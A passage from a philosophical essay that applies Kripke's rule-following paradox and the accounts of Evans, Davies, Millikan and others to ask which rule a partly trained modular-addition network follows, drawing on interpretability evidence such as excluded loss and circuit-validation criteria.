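On one of the most discussed views, meaning addition by "plus" is being disposed to give the sum when asked. Such a disposition goes beyond past answers, since a person can be disposed to answer 125 to a question nobody has ever asked her. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so nobody has a disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition to differ from addition only for those numbers.

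Kripke also objects that people have dispositions to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions fix what she means, then 28 is correct by her own rule and she has never made a mistake. He objects more broadly that dispositions only describe what a person will answer, while a rule determines what she ought to answer.

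### A rule with only 12,769 cases

The worry about finiteness doesn't apply to the plateau checkpoint, because a researcher can list its answers to every possible question and would see anywhere a rival function differed.

The finished network is therefore safe from this part of the sceptic's argument. The plateau checkpoint, however, actually computes the kind of function Kripke's sceptic had to invent, one that agrees with addition on the familiar cases and goes wrong on the rest. In Kripke's story the evidence fits addition, but at epoch 9,000 all 12,769 answers fit that function instead, and anyone who thinks the network was following addition has to explain away several thousand wrong answers.

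How we judge the checkpoint then depends on Kripke's other worry, about error. Smith's 28 looks like a mistake because we assume she was trying to add. We need a reason to assume the same about the checkpoint.

### Taking the answers at face value

On the simplest view, the checkpoint followed the function it computed, including the wrong answers. Anyone with the weights can check this without guessing what the network would have done in other circumstances.

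The main drawback of the face-value verdict is that it never lets the checkpoint make a mistake by its own rule. We can still mark its answers against the addition table, but then we are applying our own standard. Tucker (2018) argues in *Miscomputation* that a theory of computation is deficient if it can't explain how a system could compute wrongly, and by that test the face-value verdict is deficient.

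The face-value verdict also makes rules implausibly fragile. One of 575-lab's two finished networks was 99.84% accurate, so it got between about 14 and 20 answers wrong, depending on which pairs the figure covers. On the face-value verdict, that network did not follow addition even at the end of training. It followed a function that differs from addition in a few cells of the table, and it switched rules every time one of its answers changed. It seems more natural to say that it added and made a few errors.

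Even the list of answers involves some interpretation, because researchers count only the highest logit for each pair. If they first filtered the logits to keep only the key frequencies, the same weights would yield a different list. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, points out that one physical object can implement a program under one interpretation but not another. There is some reason to follow the usual convention here, since the training loss was calculated from all 113 unfiltered logits. But the convention comes from how the researchers trained the network, and someone who saw only the weights would have to guess it.

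Kripke's own response to the sceptic is less strict. He suggests we are entitled to say someone means addition if her answers agree with ours in enough cases, with no deeper fact required. This standard would count 575-lab's network as an adder despite its few errors. It would probably not count the plateau checkpoint, because its answers match ours on the pairs it was trained on but seldom on others. Similarly, a teacher would not say a child could add if the child knew only the sums she had been drilled on.

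### Addition with interference

A more generous verdict is that the checkpoint was following addition but something interfered with its answers. We often make this allowance for people, as when we say that a tired accountant who gets a sum wrong still means addition by "plus".

Noam Chomsky defended this kind of allowance against Kripke in *Knowledge of Language* (1986), using the distinction between competence and performance from his work in linguistics. Competence is what a speaker knows, and performance is what she does on a particular occasion, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. We can credit her with a rule that she often breaks, as long as the rule and these disturbances together explain her behaviour better than the alternatives do. A defender of dispositions can borrow the idea by asking what the speaker would answer without the disturbances, although Chomsky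 did not think of competence as a disposition to give certain answers.

In the checkpoint, the competence would lie in the generalizing circuit, and leftover memorization would be the disturbance. The idealized disposition would be to give the sum whenever the memorizing component did not interfere.

Kripke anticipated this reply and argued that nobody can describe the ideal conditions properly. A purely physical description has to include conditions such as a brain stuffed with enough extra matter to handle enormous numbers. Nobody knows what a person with such a brain would answer, and she might go mad. Anyone who instead stipulates that she succeeds in carrying out her intentions is assuming that she intends to add, which is what the sceptic questioned.

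The physical description is much less of a problem for a network, because researchers can remove part of the logits and run all the pairs again. The charge of circularity is harder to answer. In the earlier invented example of the held-out pair (60, 80), the circuit favours the right answer, 27, and the memorizing component favours 88 more strongly. The network would answer 27 if the memorizing component were removed, and 88 by a wider margin than before if the circuit were removed instead. Both statements are true of the same weights, so a sceptic could say that the network was following a rule on which (60, 80) gives 88, and that the circuit was interfering. Calling the memorizing component the interference assumes that the network was supposed to answer 27.

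In a 2020 proposal discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jared Warren tries to avoid the circle by describing normal conditions without mentioning meaning. On his account, a person means addition if she gives the sum in the great majority of normal situations, when she is clear-headed and not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. The share of her answers that are wrong must also approach zero as she answers more questions. Critics reply that these conditions don't rule out every quus-like function unless they implicitly require that she means addition.

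The plateau checkpoint fails Warren's test for a simpler reason. It makes its errors even when the computer runs its weights correctly, which is the closest a network comes to being clear-headed. If its held-out accuracy was below 10%, it gives roughly two wrong answers for every right one, however long the questioning continues. The memorizing component is a standing part of the network at epoch 9,000, so it is more like Smith's failure to carry than like a late night.

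A related dispute concerns how much an idealization may change the thing it describes. Simon Blackburn suggested that a person could have a disposition to add numbers she will never reach, just as an ordinary glass has a disposition to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same glass there, while a person who could handle the largest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to beat him now.

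Filtering the checkpoint's logits changes the network's own output, not its surroundings, so by Boghossian's standard the disposition to add seems to belong to the edited network. A defender could reply that the unedited checkpoint has the disposition too, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile although it won't break when dropped. The memorizing component would then be the foam. But we can tell a glass from its packing without first deciding whether the glass is fragile, and it is less clear how we could separate the two components without first deciding whether the checkpoint has the disposition to add.

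The filtered checkpoint may not add perfectly either, since restricted loss was still falling at epoch 9,000. If the filtered logits gave the right answer on only, say, 60% of held-out pairs, the idealization would also have to strengthen the circuit, which would be closer to giving someone a bigger brain. Swaroop's untrained networks of ideal waves got nearly every answer right, so adding enough structure can turn almost any set of weights into an adder. That makes an idealization that adds structure harder to defend than one that only removes it.

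Simplicity might break the tie between addition and its rivals. David Lewis argued in 1983 that adding is more natural than quadding, because quadding means doing one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. The checkpoint's actual function is far less natural than quaddition by this measure, since it may need a separate clause for each of thousands of pairs. A common objection to Lewis is that people know what they mean without first comparing how natural the alternatives are, but this has little force for a network, since nobody claims that the checkpoint knows what it means. Boghossian also objects that he sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and physical properties. Even if addition is simpler, that doesn't show that this network had reached it by epoch 9,000.

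A better way to break the tie uses only the training pairs. By epoch 9,000, the correct training answers already depended heavily on the circuit. One could say that the network's rule is the one computed by whichever part produces those correct answers, and that everything else is interference. This takes the training labels as the standard but doesn't assume that 27 is right for the held-out pair (60, 80). It seems the best reply to the charge of circularity, but it no longer relies on dispositions, because two networks could give the same answers in every condition and still get different verdicts if different parts produced their correct training answers.

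Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin's proposal in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) raises a similar difficulty. Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They develop the idea for language models, where a badly worded request can hide an ability. The checkpoint's only input is two numbers and an equals sign, so its request can't be worded better. If trying means anything for such a network, it tries every time and fails on most held-out pairs. To credit it with the capability, we would have to count filtering its logits as helping it try. That is more plausible for a filter that only removes output than for the train-only refit, which may supply part of the skill.

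### Kripke's problem in tests of language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, apply the sceptic's argument to how researchers test language models. They compare a model's training data to a person's past sums. Correct answers to new questions, even unusual ones, only add a finite number of cases to the record, so they can't establish that the model has learned the general rule.

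They consider the reply that training gives a model something like a disposition, because it determines what the model will do with any new input. They answer that we still need to know whether the disposition is for plus or for quus. Probabilities that fit one range of inputs may not extend correctly to another.

This worry is reasonable for ordinary addition, where there is always a longer number to try, but it doesn't apply to addition modulo 113, where we can list the whole disposition. It is also partly a worry about how we could know which rule a model has, whereas Kripke's sceptic grants all the knowledge anyone could want and still finds no fact that settles which rule it is.

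Barman and colleagues expect a model that has learned a rule either to extend it to new cases or to get worse gradually, because of "performance issues" such as limited memory or numerical precision. They take a sudden collapse as a sign that the model learned regularities tied to its training data. The plateau checkpoint collapses as soon as it is tested outside its training set, yet its correct training answers already depend on waves in *a*+*b*. So a collapse shows that nobody should rely on a model for new cases, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the machinery for the rule. The allowance for performance issues also raises Chomsky's problem again, since someone has to decide which failures count as performance issues.

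In one experiment, they gave models a step-by-step procedure for adding two numbers and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, correctly added 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers and 39% of pairs of 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit additions came with a correct sequence of states, so a right answer was poor evidence that the model had followed the procedure. The written states are also imperfect evidence, because a model might reach a sum by one method and write down the steps of another.

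### What the designers intended

We usually settle what a pocket calculator is doing by asking what it is for. Kripke discussed machines in a long footnote to his book and in lectures in 1984, and Burgess reconstructs the argument from a transcript of one lecture. Suppose that "nultiplication" gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it. Any real machine will jam or break down before it reaches the limit, so its outputs fit multiplication and nultiplication equally well. We can't settle which one it computes by saying that it would multiply if it never malfunctioned, because whether it is malfunctioning depends on which program it is supposed to be running. A machine with a stuck gear is a broken adder, but it is also a perfect example of whatever program produces exactly those outputs.

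We seldom notice this, because people built our machines to run particular programs. Kripke thinks that if a machine fell from the sky, nothing physical would determine which program it was running.

At epoch 9,000, the plateau checkpoint implements its own weights perfectly, but it fails as an implementation of addition on most held-out pairs. Nanda and colleagues produced the training labels by adding modulo 113, so we can say that the network is for addition and that its other answers are real mistakes. Judging the network by this purpose explains how it can be wrong, which the face-value verdict could not do, and doesn't require deciding which component is the interference.

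But the researchers had the same intention at epoch 0, when the weights were random, so by this standard the network was a faulty adder before its first update. That description isn't absurd. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, count an artefact as dysfunctional if it can't ever do what it is supposed to do, and a calculator that leaves the factory broken is still a calculator. However, the designers' intention only establishes what the network should do, so it doesn't help us date when the network started doing it. The network gets the same verdict at epochs 0, 1,400 and 9,000, even though a circuit developed in the meantime, and a network trained without weight decay would remain a faulty adder forever.

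Intentions can also conflict. Nanda and colleagues were studying grokking, so they needed a run with a long delay before the network generalised. For that purpose, a network that still failed on held-out pairs at epoch 9,000 was working as planned.

A researcher's intentions do not always depend on anything in the network either. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97 without zero are the same task under different names, so one researcher could create the labels by adding and another by multiplying. With matching symbols and starting weights, they could end up with identical networks. If intention decides what a network computes, one of these networks adds and the other multiplies. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (Buechner, 2018) extends Kripke's argument to ordinary computers and leaves aside which user gets to stipulate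 what a computer is computing.

Not everyone accepts that machines need a designer's intention. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small and natural addition to the standard account of how a physical system computes a function lets it avoid Kripke's criticisms without circularity. In outline, such accounts match a machine's physical states with inputs and outputs and require its causal workings to lead from each input to the corresponding output.

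If Stabler is right, the plateau checkpoint computes a definite function whatever anyone intended. But that function would be the one given by its actual answers, including the errors, since a computer that is working properly produces those too. His reply therefore supports the face-value verdict better than it supports the claim that the checkpoint was following addition. To conclude that it was following addition, we would have to count the presence of the memorizing component as an abnormal condition, which raises the earlier charge of circularity.

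### What training selected

Ruth Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) gives an account of purpose that needs no designer. A male hoverfly intercepts a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. He and his ancestors have made only a finite number of such turns, so a quus-like rule could fit every one. Millikan answers that the hoverfly's purpose is to follow the rule that explains why his ancestors caught females. The clause that makes the quus-like rule different never contributed to a catch, so it is not part of his purpose.

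Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, reports Buechner's objection to appeals to natural selection in general. Buechner argues that for any program evolution might have given us, another has equal survival value, so the biological facts can't determine which one we have. Millikan would presumably reply that equal survival value is not enough, because only one of the two programs explains the past successes.

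Training resembles selection in that it keeps changes that reduce the loss, although it adjusts a single network rather than a population of competitors. Buechner's objection applies exactly if the training loss is all that matters. That loss depends only on the 3,830 training pairs, so a network that matched the finished one on those pairs and answered 5 to everything else would have the same training loss. The training loss alone therefore does not favour addition over any other function that agrees with it on the training pairs.

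Weight decay can break this tie. Suppose a network contains the generalizing circuit and some extra weights whose only effect is to change its answers on held-out pairs to 5. The extra weights don't help on the training pairs, so weight decay would shrink them almost to zero within a few thousand epochs. If we count weight decay as part of the selection, rival rules that need extra weights like these are less fit than plain addition.

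This is an advantage over the evolutionary case, where nobody has shown that a quus-like program would put an animal at any disadvantage. But weight decay favours small weights whatever they compute. It favours addition here because the angle method gets the training pairs right with smaller weights than memorization needs. With few enough training pairs, storing the answers could need smaller weights than the angle method, and weight decay would then favour a lookup table.

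An account based on selection also fits the course of training better than one based on the designers' intention. At epoch 0 nothing in the network has a history of reducing the loss, so no part of it has a function yet. By epoch 9,000 the circuit has been contributing to correct training answers for thousands of epochs. But the memorizing component has such a history too. It grew in the first 1,400 epochs because it reduced the same loss on the same pairs. Both therefore have the function of getting training pairs right, and training never rewarded or penalized either for an answer to a held-out pair.

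The two components differ in how far their past success extends. The circuit contributes to the right answer for (15, 30) by an operation that it would also apply to (60, 80). If the memorizing component fits each training pair separately, its past success doesn't extend to any pair outside the training set. On Millikan's approach, answering 27 would then fall within the circuit's function, while answering 88 would be a side effect of the memorizing component. That would justify calling the memorizing component interference without first assuming that the network was supposed to add. But this argument relies on a claim about how each component produces its answers, and a record of which changes reduced the loss can't establish that claim.

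## Judging the checkpoint by how it produces its answers

Someone who wants to credit the plateau checkpoint with addition can also look at what causes its answers. In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans took a similar approach to people who understand a language but can't state its rules. He proposed crediting a speaker with the theory whose structure matches the causal structure behind her understanding.

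Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. Every sentence containing "a" is about John and every sentence containing "F" is about being bald, so "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has twenty axioms, one for each word, and a principle for combining them. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, so a speaker's use of the hundred sentences can't show which theory describes her.

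The way a speaker learns and forgets sentences can show whether she understands them through their words or has memorized a list. Suppose she has met "a" and "F" only in other sentences. If she understands sentences through their words, she should understand "Fa" the first time she hears it, and if she later forgets what "a" means, she should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. A speaker who has memorized a list has to learn each sentence separately and can forget one without losing the others.

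Evans called what the speaker has tacit knowledge, but he didn't think it was a kind of belief. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) illustrates the difference with an example from Evans that the philosopher Crispin Wright developed. A rat may avoid a food that once made it sick, but it can do nothing else with this "belief". A person who believes that a food is poisonous can also warn her family, or take small doses to build up immunity. Tacit knowledge of grammar is more like the rat's state, because it serves only speaking and understanding. The paper concludes that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge at all. That objection matters less for the checkpoint, since a network could follow a rule in Evans's sense without knowing anything about numbers.

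### Common causes

Martin Davies made Evans's test more precise in 1987. In his version, when a theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, the speaker's understanding of those sentences must have a common cause that corresponds to the axiom. Davies also wanted to distinguish a theory with 21 axioms from one with 20, so he used his paper's subtitle to ask whether a 5% difference can matter. The shorter theory builds the principle for combining words into each of the ten predicate axioms instead of stating it separately.

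Davies invented a case to show that patterns of forgetting aren't enough to tell whether a speaker has an axiom for each word. A speaker stores the meanings of all hundred sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which two kinds of nutrient keep alive. If one nutrient flows along the rows and the other along the columns, a blockage wipes out all ten sentences that share a name or a predicate. The speaker forgets as though she had an axiom for each word, although she has only a list. Davies therefore proposed looking at revision too. If a speaker has one axiom for "a" and learns that "a" refers to someone else, a single change should give all ten sentences containing "a" their new meanings, which restoring or cutting off a nutrient could never do. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* argues that this may not settle the matter, since someone might invent a more elaborate nutrient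 case that imitates revision as well.

In 1986, Christopher Peacocke placed this kind of description at "level 1.5", between Marr's levels of function and algorithm. A level 1.5 description specifies what information a system uses to reach its answers, but not the exact steps it takes. This kind of description suits the modulo-113 network. The clock and pizza methods both use the positions of *a* and *b* on a few circles, while a lookup table uses a stored fact about each pair. A level 1.5 description can therefore distinguish adding from looking up, but it can't distinguish the clock method from the pizza method.

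Networks are a hard case for Davies's condition because they often spread one piece of information over many weights, and each weight takes part in many answers. Critics have objected that the condition puts such networks in the same class as lookup tables. Davies came to think that it is only approximately true to say that networks have tacit knowledge. The modulo-113 network is an easier case than most because, although its circuit is spread over hundreds of neurons, a Fourier transform gathers the circuit's contribution to the logits into a few waves that a researcher can remove together.

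### What deletion shows about the checkpoint

If the checkpoint had memorized its training pairs, removing one stored pair should damage one answer, or two if the network also used it for the mirrored pair. If it was adding, removing a key frequency should damage answers across the whole table. Researchers can easily remove a frequency, but removing a single memorized pair is harder because nobody has shown that the network stores each pair in a separate place, so the first test remains hypothetical.

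Removing one frequency should also have a different effect from forgetting a word. A speaker who forgets "a" can't understand "Fa" at all, but in the angle method each frequency gives a complete, if crude, version of the sum, so the other four would usually still favour the right answer. Removing one would mostly shrink that answer's margin, so loss measures the damage better than accuracy does. Removing all five leaves nothing of the method in the logits.

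Excluded loss applies this test to the training pairs. It had nearly finished rising at the plateau checkpoint, so the correct training answers already had a common cause of the kind Davies requires. This would be hard to explain as a nutrient case, because a nutrient keeps a memory alive but contains no information about it, while the deleted waves vary with *a*+*b* and so indicate the answer.

On held-out pairs, the same deletion should have a different effect. In the earlier invented example of (60, 80), the network still gives the wrong answer, 88, after the circuit is deleted, but the loss rises from about 3 to about 9. The wrong answer depends on the memorizing component, and the circuit was raising the probability of the correct answer.

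The circuit might still influence some wrong answers. With five equal frequencies, the wrong candidates it scores highest are the two that lie 16 away from the right answer. If an irregular leftover decided which wrong answer won, the circuit could tip the result towards one of those two. About 1.8% of wrong answers would lie at that distance by chance. A much larger share among the checkpoint's errors would suggest that the circuit influenced them, and anyone with the saved weights could measure that share.

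The evidence from learning therefore conflicts with the evidence from loss. By epoch 9,000, the checkpoint had trained on about 34 pairs with 70 in first place and about 34 with 50 in second. A speaker who had learned those "words" should be able to combine them, yet the checkpoint fails on most new combinations. This failure suggests that it is a list, although the damage that disrupts its familiar answers suggests that it is an adder. Evans didn't face this conflict because a single structure underlies all his speaker's answers.

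### A revision test

Deletion can mislead in these networks much as it does in the nutrient case. Suppose a researcher erased the 128 values that represent 70 in the embedding. The network would lose that input for all 225 pairs containing 70, whether it added the numbers or had memorized every answer. The damage would be systematic, but it would show only that both methods depend on which numbers the network receives.

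A test closer to Davies's revision would move the embedding of 70 one step around each of the five circles, to where 71 sits, and leave the rest of its 128 numbers unchanged. A network that adds by angles should then answer 8 instead of 7 for (70, 50). Its answers for all other pairs containing 70 should also go up by one, except for (70, 70), where the answer should go up by two. A network that recognized its stored pairs from other features of the embedding would keep its old answers.

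At the plateau checkpoint, the most informative pairs would be the 68 or so training pairs that contain 70. If their answers all changed to the sums for 71, that would be better evidence than any deletion could give that the network was using the positions of the numbers, because many kinds of damage can make an answer wrong but few would produce that particular sum. If only some answers changed this way, the researcher would know which ones still depended on memory. The test would be less clear if the memorizing component also used the five circles, which it might have done to some extent by epoch 9,000.

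One could also test whether the network has a separate principle of combination, like the longer of Davies's two theories. Evidence from the finished network suggests it doesn't. Most of its neurons respond to a single frequency, so different neurons combine *a* and *b* at frequency 14 and at frequency 35. To change how the network combines numbers, one would have to make the same change five times, once for each frequency. In this respect the network is closer to the theory with 20 axioms, which builds the principle into each predicate.

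### Where the analogy strains

Evans's theories agree about all hundred sentences, and he looked at causes only because behaviour couldn't decide between them. Likewise, addition and a stored list give identical answers on the checkpoint's 3,830 training pairs, so those answers can't show which one it uses. Excluded loss is evidence that it uses addition.

There is no tie on the other 8,939 pairs. Addition gives 27 for (60, 80), but the network in the example answers 88. Using the causal structure to credit the checkpoint with addition there would mean overruling its behaviour, which Evans's argument doesn't justify. He might reasonably reply that a theory of the checkpoint should fit all its answers before anyone asks which theory fits its causes. Addition doesn't fit them all, and neither does the list of training answers, which has no entries for held-out pairs. To fit the whole table,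 a theory needs both the angle method and an account of what the memorizing component does to held-out pairs.

The analogy works for the training pairs, but a rule that covers only the pairs someone has already seen is close to what we usually mean by not having learned the rule. The claim limited to those pairs is still interesting because the circuit performs the same operation on the other pairs, even though something else determines the answer.

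### Addition wherever the circuit decides

One possible verdict is that the checkpoint followed addition on the answers that depend on the circuit, and only on those. An advantage of this verdict is that researchers could check it pair by pair, by removing the key frequencies and recording which training answers changed. Excluded loss gives only part of this information because it is an average, which a minority of badly damaged pairs can raise substantially.

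A pair-by-pair deletion test would miss cases where either component is enough by itself. In the invented example of (15, 30), a researcher could delete either component alone on the plateau and the network would still answer 45. By this test, the answer depends on neither component, although something must have produced it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a known problem for any attempt to find causes by asking what would have happened without them. It is probably less serious for the real checkpoint, where the leftover memorization was already a poor substitute for the circuit.

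Drawing the line at the final answer has a more basic problem. The circuit treats (15, 30) and (60, 80) alike, yet by this standard the checkpoint followed addition for one pair and not for the other. The difference lies entirely in what the memorizing component did. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* suggests that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without being causally efficacious. We could then say that the checkpoint's rule was real for every pair but determined the answer for only some of them. That is more accurate than saying the network stopped adding whenever it got a sum wrong, though it separates having a rule from following one.

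### Both methods, to some degree

The second possibility is that the checkpoint followed both addition and its stored list, each to some degree. This fits the gradual change that Nanda and colleagues measured. It also removes the need to find the exact epoch when the network switched from one to the other, which would be strange to look for when every measure changes smoothly.

It is hard to say to what degree the network is an adder, because the answer depends on what we measure. For the training pair (15, 30), the invented circuit supplies 6 of the 15 points on the right answer's logit, which makes the network 40% an adder. But the circuit alone would give the right answer a probability of 78%, and the memorizing component alone would give it 99%. These probabilities don't add up to 100% because probability rises steeply with the first few points of a logit and hardly at all with later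 ones. If we count correct answers instead, each component alone gets the pair right, so the network is wholly an adder by that measure.

Reliance on addition can still be a matter of degree. After the invented cleanup, the circuit supplies 12 of the 13 points, and the memorizing component alone would give the right answer a probability of only about 2%. Measured in either logits or probabilities, the circuit matters more than before and the memorizing component matters less. The rise in excluded loss is therefore good evidence that the network relied on addition more at epoch 9,000 than at epoch 1,400. Saying it was 80% of the way to addition would mean little without naming the measure.

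A philosophical account of understanding in language models also leaves room for degrees. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the modulo-113 network as their main example of what they call principled understanding. A model reaches this kind of understanding when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a circuit that connects them. They look for two signs: the model can handle new cases, and it has compressed many stored examples into one general method. They say that during grokking the network moves from rote memorization to principled understanding.

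By that description, the plateau checkpoint was partway through the transition. It had a circuit connecting the facts, but memorized answers still decided some of its outputs. It could not yet handle most new pairs, and the compression was incomplete because the weights were still shrinking. Beckmann and Queloz say the generalizing mechanism forms before the cleanup and test accuracy jumps during it. They don't say which of these marks the beginning of understanding. Their definition seems to fit the later one better, since a network that contains the principle but still depends on memorized answers hasn't completed the transition.

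They also mention a case in language models that resembles the plateau, in which researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of a syllogism, an argument in which two premises lead to a conclusion. Other mechanisms that respond to the content can override this circuit. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. If the evidence for that circuit holds up, grokking isn't the only case where a network contains a general method but a cruder one overrides it, and in a language model this may last well beyond a passing stage of training.

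### No single rule

Perhaps the checkpoint followed no single rule, so the question of which rule it followed has no answer. Its answers come from an angle method and leftover memorized responses, and no simple rule generates all of them. Similarly, Beckmann and Queloz say that language models usually solve a problem with many mechanisms working side by side. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude combines an estimate of about 92 with one mechanism indicating that the sum ends in 95 and another indicating that it ends in 5. They suggest that we study how such systems work instead of asking the yes-or-no question of whether they understand.

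Taken strictly, this verdict would rule out too much, because hardly anyone follows a rule without some mixture of mechanisms. The finished modulo-113 network also contains leftovers, which slightly raise its loss, and Beckmann and Queloz treat the five frequencies as a mild case of parallel mechanisms. An adult working out 68 + 57 on paper mixes memory with a general procedure, recalling that 8 + 7 is 15 and then carrying the 1.

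Unlike the adult's two methods, the checkpoint's conflict. The adult uses her memorized fact as a step in the general procedure, and the two together give the right sum. On most held-out pairs, the checkpoint's memorized responses and its circuit support different answers, and the memorized responses usually determine the output. In the finished network, what remains of the memorized responses almost never changes an answer. So it seems fair to say that the finished network has one rule with a little noise, and that the checkpoint had no single rule for the whole table.

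There are still facts about how the network produced its answers in smaller parts of the table. A schoolchild may know 7 × 8 by heart but have to work out 7 × 13, and we can say how she reached either answer even if she doesn't use one rule for all multiplication. The checkpoint is harder to describe because both methods contribute to every logit, so even a single answer may come from a mix of the two. It can be true both that the network followed no single rule across the whole table and that addition accounted for much of its success on the training pairs.

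### Whether the causal structure is unique

Each of these verdicts assumes that researchers can discover the network's causal structure. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network pick out a single explanation. They trained very small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

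The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could produce all its answers alone, and found 85. Then they started from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps of each algorithm. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

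On this evidence, a perfect score on such a test does not prove that a network uses one algorithm rather than another. Evans turned to causes because two theories could fit the same behaviour, so his approach would face a similar problem here, where two algorithms fit the same causes, at least as far as the test can detect.

The XOR result is less damaging to the broad claim about the modulo-113 network than it might appear. XOR has only four combinations of inputs and a single yes-or-no output, so very different algorithms can match a network's behaviour by coincidence. An account of the finished modulo-113 network has to fit 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs. Researchers can still disagree about the steps, as the dispute over the clock and the pizza shows. But those two methods draw on the same information about the two inputs, so they agree at Peacocke's level. The evidence could therefore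 rule out a stored list even if it didn't show which of the two methods the network uses.

The objection is stronger against the division of the checkpoint into a circuit and a memorizing component. Excluded loss separates the two by the key frequencies, but the causes of the network's answers may not divide that way. Some of the memorization could use the key frequencies, and early parts of the angle method could use frequencies that later disappeared. A different division would give different figures for how far the checkpoint followed each method, though only a very different one could make the training answers independent of the waves in *a*+*b*.

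Méloux and colleagues consider giving up the demand for a unique explanation and accepting any that predicts what the network will do and how it will respond to changes. That may be enough for practical purposes. An account that correctly predicted the effect of moving 70 around its circles would be useful even if it had rivals. But anyone who wants to use the causal structure to decide which rule the checkpoint followed can't settle for this, because rival explanations could support different answers.

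### Stricter standards for an explanation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter alternative, in which every step of the algorithm offered as an explanation should match a stage of the network. It treats the explanation as a human-readable program and requires two translations. One turns the network's internal activity into the program's symbols, such as a position on a circle. The other turns the symbols back into activity that the rest of the network can use.

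They state four main conditions, or axioms. Each allows the explanation to fail on a small share ε of inputs:

1. After any number of steps, the program and the network should have reached the same intermediate result.
2. Each step of the program, given the network's own intermediate result, should produce the network's next one.
3. Replacing the network's first few stages with the program's first few steps should leave the network's answer unchanged.
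4. Replacing any one stage with the corresponding step should also leave the answer unchanged.

For example, the first condition can be written as

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\alpha_i(t_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_0(x))\right] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is an input from a chosen set *D*, *t*ᵢ(*x*) is the network's activity after stage *i*, and αᵢ translates that activity into symbols. α₀ translates the input, and *h*ᵢ runs the first *i* steps of the program.

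The steps need to be tested together as well as separately because small errors can accumulate. If each of four steps disagrees with the network on 5% of inputs, the whole program could disagree on up to 20%. Palumbo and colleagues say the original evidence from Nanda and colleagues resembles what the second and fourth of Palumbo's conditions require, but doesn't cover the first and third. They tested Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition themselves and report evidence that it satisfies all four.

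This partly answers the problem of rival explanations. Palumbo and colleagues criticise the measure that Méloux and colleagues used to match algorithms to neurons, because it compares outputs after a change without directly checking the intermediate results. Their own conditions should eliminate some rivals that reach the right output by the wrong steps. But Palumbo and colleagues don't prove that only one explanation will survive, and they describe the conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Researchers also still choose the translations, and with a permissive enough translation they could find almost any symbol in a network's activity.

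The conditions compare the program with the network's own answers, so nobody has to decide which answers are correct. This makes them a good but demanding test of what the plateau checkpoint was doing. If its held-out accuracy was below 10%, plain addition would match its answers on at most 37% of the whole table. Addition would therefore fail the first condition unless ε were at least 63%, which is too generous to be meaningful. Replacing the middle of the network with perfect angles would also fail, because it would remove the leftover memorization and correct many wrong answers, and any changed answer counts as a failure under the conditions.

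If *D* is limited to the training pairs, addition would match nearly every answer and might satisfy all four conditions. The result thus depends on which inputs the explanation must cover. To explain the whole table, a researcher would have to add the memorizing component to the program and predict, for instance, that (60, 80) gives 88. Nanda and colleagues' measurements treat that component as whatever is left after filtering. That is enough to show that the circuit was active, but it doesn't explain the errors. A full explanation of the checkpoint would have to describe the remainder more simply than by listing several thousand wrong answers, and there may be no such description.

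## Asking whether later training can settle the earlier rule

The verdicts so far depend on what the plateau checkpoint contained and did at epoch 9,000. Within about 5,000 more epochs, the same run produced a network that adds. One could argue that the checkpoint was following addition because its training led to addition.

That thought conflates two claims. The first is that later training *reveals* what the checkpoint was following, much as a grown tree can show that a seedling was an oak. The seedling was already an oak, and a botanist could have found that out sooner by examining it. The second is that later training *makes it the case* that the checkpoint was following addition, so the same weights with a different future would have been following something else.

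Researchers rely on the first claim whenever they use a finished network to decide what to look for earlier in its training. This risks hindsight bias but is not otherwise puzzling. The second claim is much stranger, though some philosophers defend a version of it that applies to words.

### Words that get their meaning from later use

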